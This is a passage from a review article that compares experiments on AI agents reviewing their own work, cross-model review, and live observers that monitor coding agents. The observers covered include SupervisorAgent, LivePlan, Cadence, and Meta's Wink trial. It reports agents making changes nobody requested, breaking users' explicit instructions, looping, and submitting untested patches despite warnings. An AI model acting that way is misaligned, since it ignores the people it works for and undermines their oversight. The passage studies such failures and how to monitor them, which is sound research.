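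Repeated review also added mostly false findings when it was done in fresh sessions. Song's follow-up, *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), found that a second independent review caught about half a planted error more per item and produced four or five more false findings. The extra critics in the harness experiment improved the final work, but they could test their suspicions by running the product.

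The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported that a fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song withdrew the broader claim after discovering that the advantage came from the first of the three runs. Song also excluded one self-review run as unverifiable because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. The result is fragile, since keeping that run would have made all three comparisons significant.

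The experiment could also underestimate the value of a fresh session. Most fresh sessions produced reviews in English, and the automatic scoring may have missed some matches because it compared them with Korean descriptions of the errors. The errors were also planted, so the original conversation probably contained no arguments for them. An agent reviewing its own mistake has usually just argued for it, and a fresh context may matter more in that case. A fresh review is a sensible default because it requires only one short extra session and did not lower the score, although this experiment did not prove that it helps.

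### One set of solutions, three reviewers

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, kept the reviewer's context the same and changed its model. The agent, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems once each and got 52 right. Three reviewers then judged the same solutions, so differences between the reviewers could not come from luck in the agent's attempts. The reviewers were the agent's own model; gpt-oss-20b, a mid-tier model from another family; and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems.

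Each reviewer received the problem and the solution, but not the reference answer, and either accepted the solution or rejected it with a critique. After a rejection, the agent had one chance to revise. A program compared the final number with the reference answer.

| Reviewer | Final accuracy | Wrong answers rejected (recall) | Correct answers rejected | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
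| None | 52% | – | – | 668 |
| Same model | 58% | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 2,207 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 64% | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 3,511 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | 1,353 |

The gain with gpt-oss-20b was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0005), but the gain with self-review could have been (p = 0.146). The weak reviewer doubled token use without changing any answers. Self-review used roughly 26,000 tokens for each additional correct answer, and review by gpt-oss-20b used roughly 24,000.

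Tanveer then sorted the rejections by what happened to the answer. A repair turns a wrong answer into the right one, and damage turns a right answer into a wrong one. A miscorrection replaces one wrong answer with another. If the agent returns the same answer, the rejection counts as no change.

| Result of the rejection | Same model | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | 9 | 12 |
| Miscorrection | 23 | 12 |
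| No change to a wrong answer | 9 | 3 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 |
| No change to a correct answer | 15 | 1 |
| Total | 59 | 28 |

Only repairs and damage affect the final score:

final correct answers = initially correct answers + repairs − damage

For self-review this gives 52 + 9 − 3 = 58, and for gpt-oss-20b it gives 52 + 12 − 0 = 64.

### Why the reviewer that detected the most did not help the most

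The self-reviewer caught 14 more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b did, but its rejections led to fewer repairs. Most of its valid rejections ended in another wrong answer, since a reviewer can detect an error without knowing the right answer. This is common in self-correction and in debates between models. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found that when a model changed an answer on reasoning tests in these settings, the new one was wrong 53% to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task.

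The self-reviewer also had a high detection rate partly because it rejected many answers. In one case it rejected the correct answer, 17, using a geometric argument that did not apply to the problem, and the agent changed its answer to 7.

The self-reviewer looked safer than it was because the agent kept its original answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections. If the agent had changed its answer all 18 times, accuracy would have fallen to 43% (52 + 9 − 18), below the result with no review. The three answers it did change all became wrong, because any change to a correct number makes it incorrect. A developer who sees little damage should therefore check how often the agent follows the reviewer's advice, since a new version of the agent that complies more readily could turn the same false rejections into failures.

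Good advice can also be wasted if the solver ignores it. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two designs on 4,181 olympiad problems, using the same model in every role. In the first, a dedicated reviewer sent criticism to a solver. In the second, three peers discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it. The reviewer's warnings were right more often than the peers' (86% against 64%), but useful criticism changed the answer only 34% of the time, compared with 94% among the peers. The peers solved more problems (89.2% against 85.2%) but used about 50% more tokens. The designs differ in too many ways to attribute the gap in accuracy only to how often criticism changed the answer. Requiring the solver to acknowledge the criticism lowered accuracy, while putting the criticism directly into its working context brought a partial improvement.

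Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's capability mainly affects which answers it rejects, not how well the agent repairs them. The claim about rejections is well supported, because the self-reviewer rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, and the reverse never happened. The claim about repairs is less certain. Three additional repairs accounted for half of the six-answer gap in final accuracy. When the agent changed an answer after a rejection, it ended up correct 50% of the time with gpt-oss-20b and 26% with self-review, but there were too few cases to tell whether that difference was real.

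The two stronger reviewers' final accuracies, 64% and 58%, also did not differ significantly (p = 0.238). The experiment cannot show why gpt-oss-20b was more precise, because model family and capability changed together. It may have different blind spots from the agent, or it may be better at checking mathematics. A rate limit cut off 16% of its reviews, which counted as acceptances, so its true recall may be higher.

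### Reversing the writer and the reviewer

Having two models swap roles is one way to separate the effect of the reviewer's capability from the effect of using a different model from the writer, since the two models differ equally in either order. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, using Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on 116 competitive programming tasks. The reviewer read the problem and the writer's draft, then wrote the final program itself, so the result didn't depend on the writer following its advice. The reviewer couldn't run code.

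| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's score by 18 points, but GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's by almost 9. The reviewer therefore has to be good at the task as well as a different model, at least when it can only read the code.

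GPT-5.5 gained 13 points from reviewing its own drafts, about 70% of what it gained from Claude's review. The total cost was $0.31 per task with self-review and $0.44 with Claude's review. But Claude working alone solved more tasks than GPT-5.5 with Claude's review, and cost $0.23 per task. A developer with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the code without a review.

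Different models can still find different errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song had models from other developers review the 30 Korean items. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, compared with 64 for two reviews by Claude. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 came close to the mixed pair. On the 29 items where every review succeeded, they found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. The gain over two Claude reviews may therefore reflect GPT-5.4's ability as much as its different training. These totals also leave out false findings, some of which came from gaps in the other models' knowledge, such as reports that a real tool did not exist.

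### Do models defend their own drafts?

Self-review would have a more basic problem if models refused corrections to their own work. Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a particular word. They selected drafts that broke an instruction and paired each with an edit that the program confirmed would fix the problem without breaking another instruction.

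The model that wrote the draft then decided, in its original conversation, whether to accept the edit. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation. Neither was told that a program had verified the edit. Across 85 drafts by four mid-tier models, the models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of the good edits, and the models from other families rejected 20.4%. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7). The experiment therefore found no sign that models reject good edits more often when the draft is their own, but it could have missed a small effect.

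The comparison changes both the context and the model, and the outside models differed widely in strictness. Their rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%, while the author models' rates were between 14% and 18% in all four families. An unusually strict outside model could hide an author model's bias. Results might also differ for newer and stronger models, or for revisions of something less clear-cut than capital letters.

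This result is compatible with the generous self-ratings that Khullar and colleagues found, because the tasks differ. To rate a patch, a model has to find out whether anything is wrong. In Guey and Bougault's test, someone had already found the problem and written the correction, so the model only had to recognise that it was an improvement. A model may therefore accept a concrete correction to its own work even if it would not have found the mistake itself. When models did reject a good edit to their own work, they nearly always gave a specific objection, such as that it spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, which the checking program did not test.

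### When self-review may be good enough

Self-review is therefore most promising when something other than the model's judgement detects the failure, such as a test suite, a compiler or a database check. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found that recent models asked whether a piece of code was correct were right only 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. They also gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code from the last. The share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59% when a message told agents only that verification had failed and that they had one chance at a repair. A developer with reliable tests may get more from returning the results to the agent than from having a second model read the code.

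Self-review can also be better when the only alternative is a weaker model. GPT-5.5 broke far more of Claude's programs than it fixed, while Claude's own review did no net harm. In that situation, a fresh session with the agent's own model is safer, and no review may be just as good.

The benefit of self-review also depends on how often the agent is already right. In the experiment by Tanveer, self-review repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers and damaged 3 of 52 correct ones. At the same rates, an agent that solved 90 of 100 problems would have about two answers repaired and five damaged. Repairs and damage would balance at an accuracy of roughly 76%. That figure is very rough because it rests on only three damaged answers, and a better model would probably also be better at reviewing its own work. But the programming results are consistent with this pattern, since self-review helped GPT-5.5, which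 started at 72%, and made no difference for Claude, which started at 91%.

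## Experiments that add a live observer to a running agent

A live observer can save tokens that a review after the run cannot, because it can redirect an agent that is following a wrong approach or stop it early, provided that its interruptions do not disrupt runs that are going well.

### Handing a stuck agent to a person

Xu (2025), in *Agentic Metacognition*, described a simple observer for low-code agents, which people assemble from ready-made parts with little programming. The observer is a second layer that reads the agent's plan, next tool call and recent actions, and applies three rules. It steps in if the agent keeps making the same call with the same parameters (more than three times, for example), if a task or call takes unusually long, or if the task looks too complex or important for the agent. It then hands the task to a person rather than attempting a repair, and includes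 the conversation, any partial results and an explanation of what went wrong.

In a test of a prototype, the agent succeeded in 388 of 512 runs without the observer layer (75.8%) and 432 of 517 runs with it (83.6%). The average run took 12.3 times as long with the layer.

Neither result is strong evidence about real agents. The average run lasted 10 microseconds without the layer and 123 with it, which is too short for a single call to a language model. The layer added about a tenth of a millisecond, a negligible delay in a run that lasted minutes. Human help can't explain the higher success rate, because the monitored agent had 39 fewer failures but the layer handed over only three tasks, and only one of those ended in success. Xu also tested just one predefined type of failure. The experiment doesn't show how well handing a stuck agent to a person works, though the idea is sensible.

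### SupervisorAgent

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, tested a more elaborate observer called SupervisorAgent on systems of several cooperating agents. The supervisor is a language model. Calling it after every step would cost too much, so an ordinary program first checks each step for four conditions, in this order:

- A sub-agent has delivered its final report to the agent that manages it.
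- A tool call or piece of code has produced an explicit error.
- The agent may be working inefficiently. On the main benchmark, the program assumed this after five identical tool calls in a row, and also at every eighth step as a routine check.
- A tool has returned more than 3,000 characters.

If none of these applies, the run continues without a call to the supervisor. Otherwise, the supervisor receives the overall task, the agent's own part of it, the agent's recent actions and a summary of the latest step. For suspected inefficiency, it also receives a record of what all the other agents have done. It then chooses one of four actions:

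| Action | Effect | Available for |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The agent carries on | Suspected inefficiency |
| Provide guidance | The supervisor adds a hint to the tool's output | Errors, suspected inefficiency |
| Correct the observation | The supervisor replaces the tool's output with a corrected or shorter version | Errors, long outputs and reports |
| Run a verification | Another agent investigates a question, and the supervisor adds its findings to the output | Errors |

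The option to approve matters because repetition is sometimes necessary, for example when an agent reads a long table page by page. The harness also limits the supervisor to two pieces of guidance per sub-task, so that it can't keep sending guidance to an unresponsive agent indefinitely.

Correcting the observation is riskier than adding a hint, because the agent never sees the original output. Lin and colleagues found that apparent clutter, such as the structure of a web page or a notice that the text has been cut off, can help an agent decide where to look next. Shortening the output too much therefore made some results worse.

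The main test used GAIA, a benchmark of questions at three levels of difficulty that require web browsing and other tools. Both the agents and the supervisor ran on GPT-4.1.

| GAIA level | Accuracy without supervisor | Accuracy with supervisor | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 62.3% | 62.3% | −13% |
| 2 | 53.5% | 51.2% | −35% |
| 3 (hardest) | 19.2% | 26.9% | −29% |
| All | 50.9% | 50.9% | −30% |

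With the supervisor, the agent answered two fewer questions correctly at level 2 and two more at level 3, so there is no good evidence that the supervisor helps more on hard questions. The saving in tokens is much clearer. Average use fell from 528,000 tokens per question to 371,000, including about 57,000 used by the supervisor. But the average run took longer, at 321 seconds instead of 234.

The supervisor saved 17% of tokens when the system had two attempts at each question and 26% when it had three, but only about 2% on level 1 in both cases. On a set of basic Python problems and a reading-comprehension test, it saved only 6% to 7%, and scores fell by just over one point.

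### How much of the saving came from diagnosis?

To see which parts of SupervisorAgent mattered, Lin and colleagues removed them one at a time and ran GAIA again.

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens saved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 50.9% | – | 234 s |
| Full SupervisorAgent | 50.9% | 30% | 321 s |
| Without shortening of long outputs | 49.7% | 16% | 236 s |
| Without error correction | 47.9% | 33% | 281 s |
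| Without guidance on inefficiency | 48.5% | 31% | 272 s |

When the supervisor doesn't shorten long outputs, the saving drops from 30% to 16%. Shortening accounts for 85 of the 87 seconds of added time, because the supervisor has to read and rewrite each long output.

Shortening tool outputs may account for well over half of the token saving. Shortening plus either error correction or guidance saved as many tokens as the full system, but nobody tested shortening alone. A developer whose main aim is to cut token use should try shortening tool outputs before building an observer that diagnoses failures.

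Lin and colleagues argue that error correction and guidance protect accuracy, because accuracy fell when they removed either one. The drops amount to four or five questions and could easily be chance. Even with both parts, the system was no more accurate than without a supervisor.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to judge an intervention from a pair of runs. The task was to identify the maker of some dog harnesses in a photo and find a story on its website from a particular date. Without a supervisor, the agents scrolled through web pages and searched repeatedly, then gave up. In the supervised run, an agent was scrolling through an 82-page blog when the supervisor told it to search by date, and the agent then found the story. The advice was good, but it would not have fixed the unsupervised run, where the agents had picked a different company and were looking through the wrong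 website.

### Turning a coding run into phases and loops

Fixing a bug usually means finding the faulty code, changing it and then testing the change, and an observer of coding agents can use this order. For *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that labels each step of a trajectory L for locating the bug, P for patching it or V for validating the patch. A run with five searches, five edits, another search, another edit and a test becomes L₅P₅LPV. A run that becomes L₆P ended without a test.

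The same command can belong to different phases. If the agent runs the tests before editing anything, it is probably trying to locate the bug, so the program labels the step L. If the agent runs them after an edit, the program labels the step V.

The program also draws the run as a graph. Each distinct action is a node, and arrows show the order in which the agent took them. When the agent repeats an earlier action, the arrow returns to an existing node and forms a loop.

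Simple rules can then detect problems during the run in under 10 milliseconds, without a language model. If the agent skips a phase or gets stuck in a loop, the monitor discards the latest step and returns a fixed message, such as an instruction to choose one decisive next step. If the agent stays in one phase for too long, the monitor keeps the step and adds advice, because it can't identify which step was the mistake.

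Liu and colleagues tested the monitor with three models on 86 tasks where the coding agent SWE-agent had repeatedly gone wrong in these ways. Success rates rose by 7 to 24 percentage points, or about 19 solved tasks instead of 9. Runs were also 30% to 60% shorter.

The scoring favoured the monitor, though. Without the monitor, a task counted as solved only if the agent solved it in all the repeated runs (at least two) that showed the problem. With the monitor, the agent apparently had to solve it just once. An agent with a 50% chance of success would pass one run half the time but two runs in a row only a quarter of the time, so a monitor with no effect could appear to double the success rate. The evidence that runs were shorter is more convincing, because Liu and colleagues averaged step counts across the repeated runs.

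Looping fell from 100% of the selected runs to 0–9%, but part of this drop is automatic because the monitor deletes blocked steps from the record. The agents complied less with the expected order of phases, which 9% to 18% of monitored runs still broke. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent may submit a patch without testing it, even after a warning, if it judges the patch good enough.

The rules may also suit weak agents better than strong ones. In an analysis of 4,000 runs without the monitor, many successful runs included repeated or roundabout searches. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more tasks than the other models and also searched this way more often, apparently because it gathered more context. A rule against long searches could interrupt work that helps such an agent succeed.

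### LivePlan

Several of the same researchers developed these rules into an observer called LivePlan. In *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) argue that one model should not both judge a run and advise the agent, because a model that has to give advice tends to find a problem. LivePlan therefore uses rules to judge the run and calls a language model only when a rule fires.

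The rules cover ten problems. LivePlan blocks the agent's next action for five of them: patching before locating the bug, finishing without a patch, submitting without a test, looping in reasoning, and looping in actions. It lets the action go ahead but adds advice for the other five: repeated actions and long stretches of searching, reproducing the bug, patching, or validating.

A stretch counts as long after seven steps in the same phase. The longest stretch averaged 5.6 steps in successful runs and 7.6 in failed ones. These averages are close, so the rule will fire in some successful runs.

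The advisor receives the issue, the recent steps, its own previous advice and a standard message about the problem. It suggests only the next step, since a wrong plan for the whole run would do more damage. LivePlan calls the advisor at most once every five steps and otherwise sends the standard message. If LivePlan has blocked five actions in a row, it lets the next one through.

The main test used the Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified. The advisor was always stronger than the agent.

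| Agent's model | No observer | Rules with standard messages | Advisor every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8% | 25.0% | 28.8% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2% | 18.9% | 26.1% | 28.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5% | 54.2% | 54.5% | 58.0% |

The advisor itself cost $0.01 to $0.06 per task and added roughly 6 to 40 seconds. The total cost per task rose from $0.05 to $0.15 with DeepSeek-V3, partly because the agent stopped skipping steps and its runs became longer. The total rose from $0.78 to $1.04 with Gemini and stayed at $0.24 with MiniMax.

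LivePlan outperformed the regular advisor because it caused fewer new failures. Across the three models, the agent solved 99 tasks with the regular advisor that it had failed alone, compared with 92 with LivePlan. But it also failed 44 tasks with the regular advisor that it had previously solved, compared with 11 with LivePlan. LivePlan gave advice in 83% to 94% of runs, but it averaged only 1.5 to 3 interventions per run, compared with 3 to 7 for the regular advisor.

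One of the regular advisor's failures shows how frequent advice can hurt. At step 10, the agent opened the code that contained the bug. The advisor wrongly concluded that the agent had not found it and recommended more exploration. At step 15, the advisor suggested a patch, but the agent had already decided to finish.

To reduce the effect of random variation between runs, Liu and colleagues ran the unmonitored agents twice on SWE-bench Pro and counted only tasks with the same result both times. LivePlan's gains shrank by more than a third, to between 3.4 and 9.9 points, and its lead over the regular advisor with Gemini fell to a single task. LivePlan still did best with all three models, but the advantage of rules over regular inspection looks much less certain than the benefit of having an observer.

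LivePlan can also interrupt a useful search. In one run, MiniMax-M2.5 was exploring the code when a rule fired at step 14. The advisor correctly listed all five changes that the fix required. The agent made some of them, later reversed a correct one, and submitted an incomplete patch. Liu and colleagues reasonably blame the agent for not following correct advice, but without an observer, the same model had kept exploring until step 24 and then solved the task.

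### What rules cannot detect

An agent can go through every phase in the right order and still write the wrong fix. The agent in the refund example would break none of LivePlan's rules, since it read a specification, wrote the code and ran its tests. *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by running LivePlan on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The agent failed 152 of them, and in 35 of those runs LivePlan never gave advice. The agent had edited the wrong code, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the problem.

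Wang and colleagues also object to inspecting every run at the same fixed interval. They first ran an agent alone and sorted the tasks by whether it solved them, then added an observer and varied how often it inspected the run. The agent solved 23.9% of the tasks it had failed alone when the observer inspected every three steps, but only 14.2% when it inspected every 15. On the tasks the agent had already solved, it succeeded at least 88% of the time with any interval, so frequent inspections mostly wasted tokens on those tasks.

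Nobody knows in advance which group a task belongs to. Their observer, Cadence, therefore adjusts its schedule to what it finds. A language model first inspects the run at step 5, reading the recent steps and the action that the agent is about to take. It then chooses between two responses:

- *Advice.* The action goes ahead, and Cadence adds guidance for later steps. The gap before the next inspection grows by two steps, up to a maximum of 20.
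- *Replacement.* Cadence discards the action before it runs, and the agent has to propose another with the guidance in view. The gap returns to five steps.

If the first two inspections lead to advice, the next ones come at steps 12 and 21. If Cadence replaces the action at step 21, it inspects the run again at step 26.

In one run, the agent had to fix how the web framework Django deletes database records. Django has a standard route and a faster one for simple records, and the agent changed the standard route although the bug was in the faster one. When the agent tried to submit, Cadence detected the mismatch and discarded the submission. The agent then moved the change to the faster route and solved the task. A rule that only checked for a missing phase would not have found this mistake.

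Wang and colleagues compared the observers on two coding agents, mini-swe-agent and Moatless. Gemini 2.5 Flash powered the agents, and GPT-5.2 powered the observers.

| Observer | mini-swe-agent: solved | Tokens per task | Moatless: solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 1.42M | 24.0% | 0.32M |
| Every five steps | 34.0% | 1.75M | 30.7% | 0.39M |
| LivePlan | 26.7% | 1.47M | 35.3% | 0.51M |
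| Cadence | 42.3% | 1.03M | 39.7% | 0.48M |

Cadence solved the most tasks with both agents, although its lead over LivePlan on Moatless could be due to chance (p = 0.12). LivePlan beat regular inspection on Moatless, as it had in its developers' own experiment, but lost to it on mini-swe-agent. This is probably because Moatless has 11 clearly defined tools, while mini-swe-agent does everything through free-form shell commands, which are harder to sort into phases. Rules written for one harness may therefore not work as well in another.

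### Better timing or more authority?

Unlike the regular observer, Cadence has a flexible schedule and can discard an action. Further tests on mini-swe-agent suggest that the ability to discard actions mattered more for the success rate than the flexible schedule.

| Schedule | Response | Solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every five steps | Advice only (the regular observer) | 34.0% | 1.75M |
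| Every five steps | Advice or replacement | 42.0% | 1.20M |
| Every seven steps | Advice or replacement | 33.3% | 1.03M |
| Flexible | Advice only | 35.0% | 1.11M |
| Flexible | Replacement only | 38.0% | 0.99M |
| Flexible | Advice or replacement (Cadence) | 42.3% | 1.03M |

When the observer inspected every five steps, letting it replace actions raised the success rate from 34% to 42%. Switching to the flexible schedule then added almost nothing to the success rate but reduced token use by 15%. The schedule helped more when tokens were limited, since inspecting every seven steps used as many tokens as Cadence but had a success rate nine percentage points lower.

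Cadence's success rate depended on its settings. It was 42.3% when the gap grew by two steps after each piece of advice, and 34.0% when the gap grew by six. The published setting was the best of the five that Wang and colleagues tried on the same 300 tasks, so Cadence might do slightly worse on new ones.

They also criticise asynchronous observers such as Wink, because a serious error can grow while the observer prepares its advice. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They modelled their every-five-steps observer on Wink but made the agent wait for it, so that differences in response time would not affect the comparison. Their experiment therefore can't show how much less an asynchronous observer helps when its advice arrives late, or how much waiting time it saves.

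Two people also examined 284 runs in which the agent had failed despite Cadence. They attributed 58% of the failures to the observer, which had misdiagnosed the problem, given poor guidance or inspected the run too late. In most of the others, the agent accepted good advice but did not carry it out fully. It ignored the advice completely in only eight runs. Counting any reaction to advice as uptake would therefore overstate how successful these interventions were.

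### Is a stronger model doing the work?

LivePlan and Cadence both use a strong model to help a weaker one, so part of the gain may come from the stronger model's ability rather than from monitoring. Liu and colleagues argue that the advisor must be stronger because an equally capable one would have nothing to add. Rules that sent standard messages, without a second model, produced between a quarter and two-fifths of LivePlan's gain on SWE-bench Pro, which roughly indicates how much an observer can achieve just by interrupting bad patterns of behavior.

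Neither experiment reports how many tasks the advisor would have solved alone. This matters because in the code-review experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude alone did better and cost less than GPT-5.5 with Claude as its reviewer. A developer who already pays for GPT-5.2 to watch Gemini 2.5 Flash might get better results by giving GPT-5.2 the task. Token counts can understate the cost of the observer, since its tokens may be much more expensive than the agent's.

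The gains also shrink as the agent improves. With GPT-5.2 as the observer, Cadence raised mini-swe-agent's success rate by 25 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15 with Qwen3-Coder and less than 5 with GPT-5-mini. With GPT-5-mini, the agent solved 53.0% of tasks instead of 48.3% but used about 30% more tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini finishes in fewer steps, which leaves less time for inspections. Current leading agents are much stronger than these three models, so they would probably gain less, as with critics.

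### Other ways to decide when to intervene

Researchers could also judge an observer by whether it intervenes when a person would. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) tested several kinds of trigger this way on traces of coding agents. A small language model never intervened. Stronger models intervened only when they could read the full trajectory, and their F1 scores ranged from about 0.17 to 0.40. But people disagreed about when to intervene, as they do about which step went wrong. Comparing success rates with and without the observer avoids this problem.

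*Learn then Bet* (2026) takes a statistical approach. Its monitor learns readable rules from complete past runs, using a procedure that accounts for the rate of false alarms. On SWE-bench Lite with a small Ministral agent, it saved 34% of tokens and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%, with a false-positive rate of 13.6%. If a false positive means stopping a run that would have succeeded, these figures imply that the monitor stopped about 27 of every 100 runs and reduced correct outputs from about 18 to 16. Solving fewer tasks in exchange for more reliable outputs may be worthwhile where wrong patches take a lot of work to review.

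Rules and language models can also share the decision to intervene. The live part of *AgentTether* measures how far each action has drifted from the task, with the strictest threshold for destructive actions. A language model must confirm high-risk drift before the harness intervenes. The harness stops intervening once the agent has made the expected corrections, which limits unnecessary interruptions near the end of a run, when the agent may only need to finish.

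### Self-monitoring modules that agents ignored

*Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (Xie, 2026) reports an extreme case of poor uptake in agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The agents were tiny neural networks with about 37,000 parameters, not language models, and they had to find food and avoid predators in a simple simulated world.

Xie gave each agent three self-monitoring modules. One estimated the agent's confidence and how surprising recent events were. Another predicted the agent's own internal state five steps ahead. The third estimated how much time had passed, which adjusted how strongly the agent valued later rewards. The agent received the modules' signals as extra inputs but could ignore them.

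The modules had no significant benefit in 20 repetitions, in simpler or harder versions of the world, or with longer training. Their outputs had become almost constant. Confidence, which could range from 0 to 1, had a standard deviation below 0.006, and the sense of time changed the value of later rewards by less than 0.03%. When Xie altered the modules' outputs, the agent's choices hardly changed.

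Xie then rebuilt the agent so that it could not bypass the signals. Low confidence now made it explore more, surprise made parts of the network share information, and the agent used predictions of its own state directly to choose actions. In the harder world, this agent outperformed the one with added-on modules by 0.62 standard deviations, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Most of the gain came from using the predictions to choose actions.

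However, the rebuilt agent was not significantly better than one with no self-monitoring (a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, p = 0.67). A network of similar size without the modules did about as well. Integration may only have undone some harm from the added-on modules, so the experiment does not show that self-monitoring is useful.

These results apply only loosely to language-model agents. The small networks had to learn from scratch what a confidence signal meant, while a language model can already read and follow written advice. That may be why Cadence's agents rarely ignored guidance completely. The modules were also part of the agent and trained with it, whereas SupervisorAgent, LivePlan and Cadence work from outside without retraining the agent.

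Xie's method is easier to transfer than the result. A developer can test whether an observer influences an agent by changing the observer's output and checking whether the agent acts differently. The harness could replace the real advice with a generic reminder at the same step in a random half of runs. If success rates stayed the same, any benefit would come from the interruption rather than the advice, and the developer could drop the diagnosis to save compute.

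## A live trial of an observer on Meta's coding agents

The live observers in the previous section worked on benchmark tasks, where automatic tests showed whether the agent had succeeded. Meta tried an observer on its engineers' everyday work, where there is no answer key but Meta could measure how often people had to correct the agent. *Wink* describes the trial and the observer, which is also called Wink. Thousands of Meta's developers use the coding agent through an extension to the Visual Studio Code editor. They ask it to explain, write and review code, and it can call internal tools such as build systems and databases.

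### Three classes of misbehaviour

Developers can mark a run with "Like" or "Dislike". Meta's team read hundreds of disliked runs and sorted the problems into three classes:

- *Specification drift.* The agent departs from the request, either by not following an instruction or by making changes that nobody asked for.
- *Reasoning problems.* The agent gets stuck in a loop. It might make the same tool call three or more times in a row, or keep editing one file without getting closer to a solution.
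- *Tool-call failures.* The agent repeatedly calls tools with wrong or missing arguments, or calls tools that don't exist, and doesn't correct itself.

In one example of drift, a developer asked the agent for a code review using a particular tool in its "thorough" mode. The agent instead started collecting the changes and reading the code itself. Wink told it to call the tool with the right settings, and it did.

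All three classes leave signs in the trajectory, so the observer doesn't need outside evidence to detect them. But like LivePlan's rules, Wink would probably miss the mistake in the refund example, which leaves none of these signs.

### How common the problems were

The team built a language-model classifier for each type of problem to estimate how often it occurs. They tried several models and required that at least 80% of the runs a classifier flagged had the problem. Claude Sonnet 4, prompted with examples of real complaints, did best. The first column of the table covers about 42,800 runs from five weeks of normal use, and the other two compare two of the models the agent runs on.

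| Problem | Five-week sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Made unrequested changes | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Loops | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Tool-call failures | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% | – | – |

Opus 4.5 followed instructions better than Sonnet 4.5 but got stuck in loops more often. The difference in tool-call failures could easily be due to chance. The team concluded that newer models alone would not remove all these problems, but they don't say whether the two models handled similar work. Developers may have given Opus the harder tasks.

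The 29% figure depends on the classifiers' accuracy. With 80% precision, a fifth of the flagged runs would have nothing wrong with them, and the team don't report how many problems the classifiers missed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much a single pass by a language model can overcount. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer objected to what the agent had done. A second pass rejected 46% of the flagged episodes, including cases where the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. Human reviewers then confirmed 93% of a sample of the remaining episodes. The most common problem, in 38% of episodes, was an agent breaking an explicit constraint, which fits Meta's finding that agents often fail to follow instructions.

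### Why Meta accepted late advice

Every k steps, while the agent keeps working, Wink compares the trajectory so far with the definitions of the misbehaviours. It reports whether it found a problem, which type it was and why, and gives a list of dos and don'ts. When the report is ready, the harness inserts the advice as a system reminder, which the agent reads but the developer doesn't see. The observer has its own instructions and context, but no evidence beyond the trajectory.

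The team made the observer asynchronous because developers expect quick responses. A blocking observer would have slowed every run, including the roughly 70% in which the classifiers found no problem.

The disadvantage is that advice may arrive several steps after the mistake. Suppose the observer starts after every fifth step and takes 20 seconds, and the agent takes 8 seconds per step. If the agent makes a mistake at step 6, the observer first sees it after step 10, and the harness inserts the advice after step 13. Four of the seven steps of delay come from the interval between inspections, so a blocking observer with the same interval would also have been late. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026) criticize Wink in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* because problems can go unaddressed between inspections. Wang and colleagues note that the rest of the delay is unpredictable because the speed of both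 models varies.

The agent may have fixed the mistake by the time the advice arrives, as Meta's team saw in some runs. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied 1,403 errors by agents working without an observer on websites and desktop software. When an agent recovered from an error, it typically took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. Advice that arrives seven steps late would therefore be redundant for most errors that agents can fix themselves. It could still help with errors that persist, a few of which took dozens of steps to resolve.

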